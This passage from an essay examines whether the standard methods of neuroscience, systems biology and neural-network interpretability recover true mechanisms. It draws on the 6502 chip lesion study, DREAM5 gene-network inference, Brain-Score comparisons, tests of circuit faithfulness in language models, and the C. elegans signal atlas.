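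Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, complete recordings, no random noise, and the freedom to alter any part. No neuroscientist has had all this for a brain. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of one animal, and simulated ten seconds of each game. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and didn't include the hardware for a joystick.

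They also said that success would mean arriving at something like an engineer's compact mechanistic description of the chip. That description begins with a cycle that the chip repeats continually. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on and off, and carries it out. The instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, which each store eight binary digits. A block called the arithmetic logic unit does the addition, and a later instruction may send the result back to memory.

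Each block has its own short description. The eight-digit adder is made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A gate turns inputs of 0 or 1 into an output by a fixed rule. Most computer science undergraduates learn all this. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead towards such a description.

### Wiring and lesions

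They began with the wiring, using a statistical method they had developed earlier to find cell types in nervous systems. It groups parts that connect to the rest in similar ways and over similar distances. They applied it to the area around three of the registers. One resulting group contained the transistors that hold stored values in step with the chip's clock. Two more consisted mostly of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared set of wires.

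An engineer would recognise these groups, so the method found something real. But a neuroscientist would naturally take them for different types of component, like types of neuron, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups reflect a mixture of local circuitry and the layout of the whole area. They don't show that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

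The study still depended on the wiring, which, together with the known behaviour of a single transistor, was enough to build a simulation that reproduces the chip's operation. But someone could use the simulation to predict every signal without learning what an adder is. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which responds to Lazebnik and to Jonas and Kording, links understanding to compression, as Zador does. It therefore does not count a stored simulation of the whole system as understanding.

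Next came the lesions. Jonas and Kording forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first picture. The results were:

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

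The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many. Disabling some of the 186 stopped only Donkey Kong, and Jonas and Kording joke that these might be Donkey Kong transistors. They call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions that any program can use.

A made-up example shows how the mistake could arise. Suppose a wire in the chip takes the carry from the fourth binary digit of a sum to the fifth, and a transistor sets that wire to 0 when the transistor is on. If the transistor is permanently on, the carry is always lost. The damaged chip still adds 20 and 9 correctly, because their last four binary digits are worth 4 and 9, and the total, 13, fits into four digits. But 9 plus 9 is 18, which needs a carry worth 16, so the chip gives 2.

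Suppose also that Donkey Kong adds 9 and 9 as it starts, and uses the total to find its next piece of data in memory. The other two games happen to add only pairs like 20 and 9 as they start. On the damaged chip, Donkey Kong looks in the wrong place and crashes, while the other games start normally. The transistor's job is to pass a carry from one digit to the next, whichever program is running, but an experimenter who saw only these results would conclude that it was specific to Donkey Kong. Pitfall would need it too as soon as it had to add 9 and 9, and a programmer could end Donkey Kong's dependence on it by storing the data somewhere else.

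The lesion results in this example correctly show that the transistor is necessary for starting Donkey Kong but not the other games. The mistake is to treat what a part is necessary for as a description of what it does.

The 1,565 transistors without an effect are not necessarily useless. Some may matter only later in a game, or in programs that nobody ran. Others might already have been on whenever it mattered, in which case forcing them off could have had a large effect. Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that back each other up, so Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, recommend removing parts in combinations. Even testing every pair of transistors in the 6502 would take about 6.2 million runs per game.

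### Recording the transistors

Neuroscientists often record a neuron while varying something in the outside world, and plot how its activity changes. They call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted a "spike", like a nerve impulse, each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted each transistor's rate of spiking against the brightness of the latest dot drawn on the screen in Space Invaders. Most transistors' rates changed little with brightness, but a few were strongly tuned to it. Some spiked most at one particular brightness, as many neurons do. Jonas and Kording picked out five strongly tuned transistors, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the brightness.

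They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. For example, a program might do more arithmetic while it draws a bright row of aliens than while it draws the black space below them, and transistors in the adder would then seem to prefer bright dots. The correlation would be real and might even predict new recordings of the same game, but it would disappear if a programmer made the aliens dark and the space white.

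They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Although most pairs had little or no correlation, a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them would switch at the same time. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall coordination in groups of neurons.

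A single logic gate can produce an extreme form of this pattern. An exclusive-or gate, which is part of a one-digit adder, gives a 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent tosses of a fair coin, any two of the three wires look independent, even an input and the output. But the three together take only four of their eight possible combinations, each a quarter of the time, whereas independent wires would take all eight equally often. So a group of wires can be completely dependent even when the correlations between pairs are weak. Finding this pattern in the chip didn't help Jonas and Kording identify any of its gates, because many different circuits could produce it.

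Electrodes in brain tissue often pick up the combined activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors in several regions of the chip. The averages looked much like recordings from brains. Different regions had different rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, roughly following a power law. Jonas and Kording regard the rhythms as by-products of the computation, and they had expected far sharper peaks at particular frequencies. Some neuroscientists take such a power law as a strong sign that a brain is in a state between order and disorder, known as self-organised criticality. It is very hard to believe that a processor is in this state, so the power law is evidently weaker evidence of criticality than they assume.

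They next used these regional averages to work out which parts of the chip influence which others. Granger causality is a common method for this. To test whether activity x in one region influences activity y in another, an analyst fits two models:

$$y_t=\sum_k a_k\,y_{t-k}+e_t \qquad\qquad y_t=\sum_k c_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_k b_k\,x_{t-k}+u_t$$

One model predicts y from its own past, with error e. A second model also uses the past of x, with error u. If u is reliably smaller than e, the analyst says that x "Granger-causes" y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions, and looked back over twenty time steps.

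The analysis correctly showed that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results. It also correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. However, in Donkey Kong it showed communication between two parts of the decoder that actually work independently, and in Pitfall it did not show the accumulator's real influence on the registers.

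The analysis can report a false connection if something outside the recorded regions drives two of them and one responds sooner. The past of the region that responds first then helps to predict the other, even though neither affects the other. The analysis can also miss a real connection if the program seldom uses it, or if the connection's effect is not a simple weighted sum. Nobody could have told which arrows were correct from the analysis alone, without the engineers' diagram. Even a correct set of arrows would show only that the registers affect the accumulator, not that the chip is adding numbers.

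The last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, used all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a large table of activity, X, by a product of two smaller tables, X ≈ WH, in which no entry is negative. H contains a few signals that vary over time, and W gives the amount of each signal in each transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording used six signals, because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret. They then compared these with 25 signals of known purpose in the chip. One of the six closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that determines whether the chip reads from or writes to memory.

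This was probably the most successful of the methods, since it found the clock and the read-write signal, which are real and important. But Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they already had a list of 25 named signals. Without the list, a researcher would have seen some regular pulses and a less regular one, and would have had to guess what they were for. The clock also affects a great many transistors at once, so it is easy to find, but a researcher could understand it fully without learning much about what the chip computes, or even that it follows instructions.

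### Objections

When Jonas presented this work at a workshop, some neuroscientists told him they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier. Others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. In that article the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved, and that the chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain the software is the hardware. He added that brains vary in their responses, rewire themselves as they learn, and have many circuits that can take over from one another.

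Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences and say people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they think the chip should have been the easier case. It has one kind of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it responds the same way every time. Its modules are also fewer and clearer. Backup circuits would make single lesions harder to interpret, because removing a part that has a backup may change nothing.

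Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. The three games run on the same hardware, so no part of the chip could have been devoted to Donkey Kong. An animal might well have neurons devoted to one behaviour, in which case the same inference from a lesion could be correct. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, notes that damage to a brain tends to alter behaviour subtly, whereas a damaged processor either runs or crashes. Lesions may therefore be more informative in brains, since a change in how fast an animal swims carries more information than a game that won't start. Jonas and Kording say there is little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful on brains. That goes too far for lesions, but it seems fair for tuning curves and rhythms, where the chip produced results very like those from brains.

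In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that the behaviour in the experiment was just ten seconds of activity with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording concede that they simulated only the start of each game, so many of the chip's operations would not appear in the data. Krakauer and colleagues think that even a recording of a whole game would not have been enough, because the study tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to achieve. They suggest that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the positions of objects on the screen, the scoring and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them.

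This would surely have been a better start than searching the recordings for patterns, but it might have taught her more about the game than about the chip. Someone who had worked out all the rules of Donkey Kong could write a copy of it for a different processor without knowing anything about the 6502. To learn how the chip fetches and decodes instructions, she would still have to experiment on the hardware.

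Benster describes experiments of this sort, which Jonas and Kording did not try. The experimenter controls the inputs to a small piece of the circuit and observes its output, starting with one transistor, then a few that form a gate, then larger circuits. A one-digit adder has three inputs, two for the digits and one for a carry from the previous column, so eight trials cover every case. With no inputs on, both outputs are off. With one input on, only the sum output is on; with two, only the carry output is on; and with three, both are on. Anyone who knows binary could notice that the outputs give the number of inputs that are on. An eight-digit adder has seventeen inputs and therefore 131,072 cases. A simulation could run through them all, but a person who had understood the one-digit adder would need only a small sample.

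Choosing the right piece is difficult, because there are about 7.2 billion ways to pick three transistors out of 3,510, and hardly any of them form a meaningful unit. The wiring map would help a great deal, because it shows which transistors are connected. Benster thinks this approach, combined with the map, might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. He is less sure about brains, because nobody knows what their modules are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain at all.

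Simple custom programs might also have exposed the adder. Jonas and Kording admit that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had done the same piece of arithmetic at every step. An experimenter could run one program that adds numbers repeatedly and another that only copies them. A transistor whose lesion spoils the first program but not the second probably belongs to the adder or to the circuits that control it. The 6502 also uses its adder to calculate certain memory addresses, so the copying program would have to avoid those calculations. Jonas and Kording limited themselves to the games because neuroscientists cannot run a program of their choice in an animal. That is a good reason in a test of neuroscience, but researchers who study artificial neural networks can choose any input.

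They also concede that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. People who reverse engineer chips for a living do search for structures they expect to find. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of such work, describes methods that start from a list of gates and connections, divide it into pieces, identify the modules, and recover the procedures those modules carry out. Many of these methods assume that a chip treats every digit of a number in the same way, so they look for several nearly identical copies of a circuit side by side. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) describes how analysts begin by looking for promising blocks, using automatic tools or searches based on the structures they expect. They may also start from the chip's external inputs and outputs and work inwards.

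So people who had the wiring and knew what to look for could find the missing description. Jonas and Kording set this knowledge aside because neuroscientists have no comparable list of parts for the brain. Much of what the repairman and the engineer know therefore comes from the history of design rather than from studying the device. Lazebnik's formal language might give biologists a notation for the cell, but they would still have to discover what its words should refer to. Jonas and Kording point out that if the brain is simple, someone may guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it isn't, guessing may never succeed.

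Michael Lewicki, who works on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to work out a microprocessor does not mean that a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail to work out the brain. Jonas and Kording would not necessarily disagree, since they write that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. Their experiment supports a similarly limited claim, that these methods, applied to these recordings without hypotheses about the chip's design, missed an existing compact description. Several of the methods also produced plausible false leads. Hardware engineers have succeeded, which rules out the stronger claim that no method could have found the description. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about systems that have no compact description, because the 6502 has one.

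## Tests on networks with a known answer

The 6502 has a clock and a list of instructions, and a cell or a brain has nothing obviously like them, so a biologist could reasonably doubt that a method's failure on the chip is evidence about how it would do on a cell. A known-answer test is more convincing if the test system resembles the real target, and researchers in several fields have built such systems. Systems biologists simulate a network of genes and try to recover it from the simulated data. Neuroscientists replace brain recordings with the activity of an artificial network whose design they know. Interpretability researchers train a network to carry out a procedure they chose in advance.

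Nobody knows the complete network of any living cell, so the organisers of one series of contests sometimes simulate their data. They explain in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that they accept less realism so that they can know the answer with certainty.

### The DREAM5 contest

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Genes also encode the transcription factors, so genes control one another in a large network. Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, but the measurements don't show which gene controls which. DREAM is a series of contests in which teams try to work this out from the data. Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, report on the fifth round, which used four networks:

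| Network | Genes | Transcription factors | Samples | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,643 | 195 | 805 | All 3,940 links |
| *E. coli*, a bacterium | 4,297 | 296 | 805 | 2,066 well-established links |
| Baker's yeast | 5,667 | 183 | 536 | Links supported by both binding data and evolutionary conservation |
| *S. aureus*, a bacterium | 2,677 | 90 | 160 | None good enough for scoring |

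The organisers took the simulated network's structure from known links in *E. coli* and added some random ones. They hid the names of the genes and organisms so that nobody could look up the answers. The team that entered the method *TIGRESS* recalls having to choose the settings arbitrarily because it had nothing to tune them against.

Twenty-nine teams each submitted up to 100,000 possible links, ranked by confidence, and the organisers added six widely used methods. They scored each list by its precision, the share of its links that are real, and its recall, the share of the real links that it contains. Recall rises and precision usually falls as more of a list is included, so they plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve. They compared this area with the areas for 25,000 randomly ordered lists to see how easily a method could have done as well by luck. In the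 simulated network, only about 1.2% of the possible pairs of transcription factor and gene have a real link.

The methods recovered links more reliably in the simulated network and *E. coli* than in yeast. Nearly all of them assume that when a transcription factor's gene becomes more or less active, the activity of the genes it controls changes too. Marbach and colleagues found that this holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells regulate more after a gene has been transcribed. A simulation modelled on *E. coli* could not have exposed this problem. The list of known links in yeast was also less complete, which may account for some of the difference in results.

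Even in *E. coli*, it was harder to estimate how many genes each transcription factor controls than in the simulated network. *ComHub*, a later method, makes these estimates by combining the contestants' lists. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true numbers in the simulated network, but only 0.38 with the known numbers in *E. coli*.

The methods also made different kinds of mistakes. Suppose gene A controls gene B, which controls gene C. The activities of A and C will then rise and fall together, so a method based on correlation tends to report a direct link from A to C that doesn't exist. Regression methods avoid this by keeping only the transcription factors that each improve the prediction of C. But if A really does control C directly as well as through B, A and B provide such similar information about C that regression tends to drop one of the real links. Data from gene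 knockouts helped methods find the deleted gene's targets, but also led to more false links in chains like the first one, since deleting A changes C whether or not A controls it directly.

Marbach and colleagues then pooled the 29 teams' lists by averaging the ranks they gave each link. Compared with the 35 individual methods, the pooled list came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. No individual method was as consistent, and different methods won on each network. When the organisers pooled random sets of 20 methods, the result was as good as the best or second-best member of the set 98% of the time. Pooling three methods of different types also worked better than pooling three of the same type, presumably because methods of the same type make the same mistakes. According to the review *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, other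 rounds of DREAM had similar results.

Pooling is useful when nobody knows which method suits a new organism, but it can't correct an error that all the methods share, such as the assumption about gene activity that fails in yeast.

The pooled *E. coli* network has 1,688 links, and Marbach and colleagues estimated that about half are real. They tested 53 of the new links in the laboratory. For each, they activated the transcription factor with a chemical and measured the response of the supposed target, in normal bacteria and in bacteria without that transcription factor. The results supported 23 links, or 43%. The success rate varied greatly between transcription factors. For purR, which regulates the production of some of the building blocks of DNA, the tests supported 10 of 12 links. For rhaR, which helps the cell digest a sugar called rhamnose, they supported none. No sample in the data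 came from bacteria digesting rhamnose, so the data probably included no examples of rhaR at work.

A later DREAM contest, described in *Network topology and parameter estimation*, tested prediction and structure separately. In one task, teams received a simulated network's wiring and had to estimate its parameters and forecast how three proteins would change under new conditions, which they did well. In another, they had to find three missing links, and no team found more than one. Although the tasks differed, the results fit the evidence from sloppy models that a model can forecast well without having the right parts.

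Tests with a known answer are possible in living cells, but so far only on a small scale. *Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling* reports that Cantone and colleagues inserted a five-gene network into yeast and recorded its activity over time, and that an earlier DREAM contest used their data.

### Brain models and the right candidate

Neuroscientists often compare artificial neural networks with the visual system. They show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then measure how well the network's activations predict the firing of the monkey's neurons. Brain-Score is a public ranking of many networks based on this kind of comparison. Some researchers treat a high score as evidence about the brain's wiring, for instance that the visual system relies on feedback connections.

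Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that networks of very different designs had almost the same Brain-Scores. The standard deviation was less than 0.03 in three of the four visual areas. Either the designs are about equally good models of the brain, or the scores can't be used to distinguish them.

To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network. They used six candidate models: three convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over a picture), a network with feedback connections, a transformer and a "mixer" network. The target network had the same design as one of the candidates and had learned from the same pictures, but in nearly every case it had started from different random weights. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the target, without noise, while it processed 3,200 pictures of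 objects. These conditions were better than any neuroscientist is likely to have, because the candidates included the correct design.

One common score uses linear regression to predict each target unit's responses from a weighted sum of a candidate's activations, then measures the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to pictures not used in the fit. The right design had the highest typical score for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of three of the targets. In one case, the network with feedback best matched a target without feedback. A neuroscientist who got this result from a brain would have concluded that the brain area used feedback.

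Another common score, centred kernel alignment, compares which pictures the two networks treat as similar. The right design scored highest every time, although some wrong designs came close. The gap between the right and wrong designs was clearer when the group recorded every unit. Realistic pictures also worked better than textures and noise, the kinds of picture Brain-Score used for the earliest visual areas.

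Scientists can't expect to have the brain's exact design among their candidates, and they usually have a more general question, such as whether the brain uses convolution or attention, the operation at the centre of transformers. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, excluding the targets' own designs from the candidates. The two families' scores overlapped for almost all layers. For seven layers of one convolutional target, their centred kernel alignment scores did not differ significantly.

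They also noticed that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey's neurons about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. So even a model with the brain's true design might not score higher than existing models. This would make sense if networks trained on the same task and pictures develop similar responses whatever their design, much as the networks of Mao and colleagues reached similar predictions. The scores are still useful for forecasting neural activity, but they seem to be weak evidence about its mechanism.

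### Planting a circuit in a network

Interpretability researchers can use networks whose procedure is known, whereas Han and colleagues knew only each target's design. Tracr translates a written program directly into the weights of a transformer. These weights look unlike those of a trained network, so in 2024 Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a set of small transformers, each trained to carry out a chosen program. Training makes each step of the program correspond to particular components. If someone inserts an intermediate value from one input into the calculation for another, the network's output has to change as the program's would, and components outside the chosen circuit should have no effect.

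Sun and Toneva (2026) used this technique in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* to test a way of telling whether two networks follow the same procedure. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers would hardly distinguish them.

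The method compares two networks by altering parts of one that don't matter for the task, then testing whether the altered version's internal activity is closer to the original's or to the other network's. If both networks follow the same procedure, it should be closer to each about equally often, which gives a score near 1. Pairs with the same procedure did score high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. These results are encouraging because the method distinguished procedures that produce the same answers and gave higher scores to more similar ones, though it doesn't reveal what the procedures are.

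### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, a score of how well it reproduces the full network's output when they replace the rest of the network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score.

Their main version compares probabilities. For a prompt x, the full network gives each possible answer y a probability p(y|x), and the circuit S gives it q(y|x). Over a set V of prompts, the faithfulness is

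$$F(S) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}\sum_{y} p(y|x)\,\ln\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

This is zero if the circuit matches the network perfectly and negative otherwise.

To calculate q, researchers keep the connections in the circuit and replace the signals on all the others with zeros, average values, or the signals that the network produces for a different prompt, which is called resampling. Each choice changes the inputs to the components they kept. For example, the network should complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Suppose one component picks the name to output, and another sends it the name that has already appeared twice. If the circuit includes only the first, resampling gives that component information about a different sentence. It may then pick the wrong name even though it works properly in the full network. Another circuit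 may score higher only because the wrong information affects it less. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion.

They compared circuits of equal size on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks on ordinary trained language models, including the one with John and Mary. They called a circuit better if it gave the same answer as the full network more often on 100 new prompts. For the task of choosing a year later than a given one, they counted correct answers instead. The circuits came from four automatic search methods. For the ordinary models, the table shows how often the worse of two circuits from the same method scored better on faithfulness. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in agreement in those cases, in percentage points.

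| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit half the time, or slightly less because the totals include ties. So faithfulness is a useful but unreliable guide under resampling, and not much better than chance when researchers use zeros. The errors under resampling were also small. With 100 test prompts, a one-point loss is about one prompt, so some of these pairs may have been practically equal.

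The two measures can also disagree without any distortion. If the network gives Mary 55% and John 45%, a circuit that reverses these numbers chooses the wrong name but scores only −0.02 on that prompt. If the network gives Mary 90% and a circuit gives her 60%, the circuit chooses the right name but scores −0.23. Geng and colleagues recognised this problem and found similar error rates with two other versions of the score.

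To test whether distortion caused the errors, they selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full network. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, both on new prompts and on those used to choose the signals. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside signals was enough. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so one was fairly likely to work. The restored signals may also have given a circuit information it could not have computed itself. The result would be stronger if the same restorations seldom turned correct rankings into wrong ones. Still, the test shows that a circuit's rank can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit.

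Geng and colleagues also measured agreement under resampling, so a "better" circuit is one that more closely reproduces the network's answers while it receives signals from other prompts. The planted circuits in InterpBench provide a check on this measure. In all ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the full network at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without being the real mechanism.

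The planted circuits suggest that resampling is a much safer replacement than zeros when measuring faithfulness. Geng and colleagues swapped some of a planted circuit's connections for others. With resampling, the altered circuit scored as more faithful than the original in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any task, and the average loss in agreement with the network was below half a point. With zeros, the altered circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons on one task, and the higher-scoring circuits agreed with the network 61 points less often.

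### Several circuits for one behaviour

If circuits other than the planted one work just as well, looking for a single right answer may be a mistake. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which gives a 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

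Researchers tried every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if 0.5 counts as "on" and an AND gate if it counts as "off". The researchers found 45,543 consistent descriptions, an average of about 536 per circuit. Starting from a procedure and searching for neurons that implement it also gave more than one answer. They tried two different procedures for exclusive-or, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

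These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits may differ only in a connection that hardly matters. But the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 in larger networks, with five neurons per layer instead of two. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This offers some hope for language models, which use the same weights for a huge number of tasks.

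In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They searched for a circuit for the task with John and Mary, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were 100% accurate with every other signal set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would. Removing either circuit from the network reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. Researchers often take such a drop as evidence that they have found the responsible circuit, but here removing either of two almost separate circuits caused it.

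Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for the task, with little overlap between them, and they criticise benchmarks such as InterpBench for assuming there is only one. The search may instead assemble circuits that could do the task but that the network doesn't normally use. They count about 32,500 connections in GPT-2, so there are an enormous number of ways to choose a thousand of them, and the search optimises for accuracy with everything else switched off. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights could test this. If it found accurate circuits there too, a circuit's accuracy would be poor evidence about what the trained network had learned.

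Simpler random controls have already been useful. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that randomly chosen circuits had faithfulness scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam-style questions, so a circuit that scores 0.2 on those questions may be no better than a random one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani used a stricter control on six tasks and five models. They removed the circuit for a different task, which reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own circuit, because circuits made of large components shared most of those components. Circuits made of single neurons overlapped only when the tasks were closely related.

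Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control it. Physicists have no trouble using two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Having several explanations matters more if someone wants to guarantee that a network will never do something, because disabling one circuit may leave another that does the same job.

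### Answers that nobody planted

People could write down all the planted answers above. The simulated gene network is based on links that biologists already knew, and Sun and Toneva wrote their six procedures by hand. A method that recovers such answers may still miss a procedure that no programmer would have thought of, and a network trained on a large part of the internet may contain many of those. A failure is easier to interpret than a success because, as with Lazebnik's radio, a method that fails on a small network is unlikely to do better on a large one.

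Lindsay (2022) makes this criticism of planted answers in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, and adds that researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. She would rather test the tools of neuroscience on ordinary trained networks, although nobody knows what procedures they follow. A researcher would use a tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then test it with a new experiment. The researcher can record and alter every unit, so such experiments take little time or money, and no one can blame a failed explanation on an unrecorded brain region. Lindsay and David Bau later argued in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* that neuroscience badly needs tests of this kind.

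Lindsay argues that tools for studying brains can be tested on artificial networks even though the networks aren't brains, just as a good tool should work on two species of animal even if it shows that they solve a task differently. A network only has to satisfy the tool's assumptions, and it resembles a brain more than a microprocessor does, since its units add up weighted inputs and work in parallel. Studies of artificial networks have already cast doubt on one popular tool, the tuning curve. They found that units with sharp tuning often matter little for a network's performance, and that networks with more of them sometimes perform worse.

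Because this approach has no known answer to check against, a hypothesis may pass its test even though thousands of incompatible ones would also have passed, as the tiny exclusive-or network shows. The obvious remedy is to choose experiments for which the rival hypotheses predict different results. For vision, Han and colleagues suggest checking whether widely separated parts of a picture affect each other's processing. In a densely connected network, they can do so within a single layer, but in a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers responds to only a small patch.

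## Complete wiring maps and whole-cell models

Biologists can answer some questions about a system's design by looking directly at its parts. They have a connectome, a complete map of the connections between neurons, for a small worm and for the fruit fly. For many bacteria they have a list of every gene, and in one case they chose the genes and built the genome themselves. These systems are a good test of whether having every part is enough to understand a living system.

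### The worm's wiring and its signals

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after tracing the neurons through electron microscope images of very thin slices. Many people hailed it as a blueprint for the flow of signals in the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Later groups worked to fill gaps in the map, but Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

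A connectome shows which neurons touch and in how many places. It often doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strong or fast it is, or whether the animal is using it at the moment. Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton therefore measured the signals directly in the worm *C. elegans*. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, aimed a neuron-sized spot of light at one cell, and watched the others for the next 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

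In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps in the wiring between two neurons rose. However, many directly connected pairs showed no response.

A signal can also reach a neuron through other neurons, so it isn't fair to compare the responses with direct connections alone. Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using the number of synapses (contacts through which neurons signal) as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones. But the simulation's R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, which means guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The group then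 used a computer to optimize the connection strengths and which connections excite or inhibit, without adding any connections, and the fit improved but was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal outside their synapses. They release molecules such as neuropeptides, small protein fragments that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the group stimulated it. Three of the types that responded had not done so in the simulation. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release such molecules normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that showed a response in normal worms but not in the mutants, and these may communicate entirely outside synapses. Their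 signals were about as fast as the others.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of this second network by working out which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. In their map, the network is densely connected. A peptide and a matching receptor show only that two neurons could communicate, so the map has the same weakness as the wiring diagram.

The engineered worms crawled at no more than about a fifth of the normal speed, and the statistical test was strict enough to miss weak connections. Responses also varied between worms and between trials in the same worm. Despite these limits, the measured signals predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

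### Why mismatched modules don't make the wiring useless

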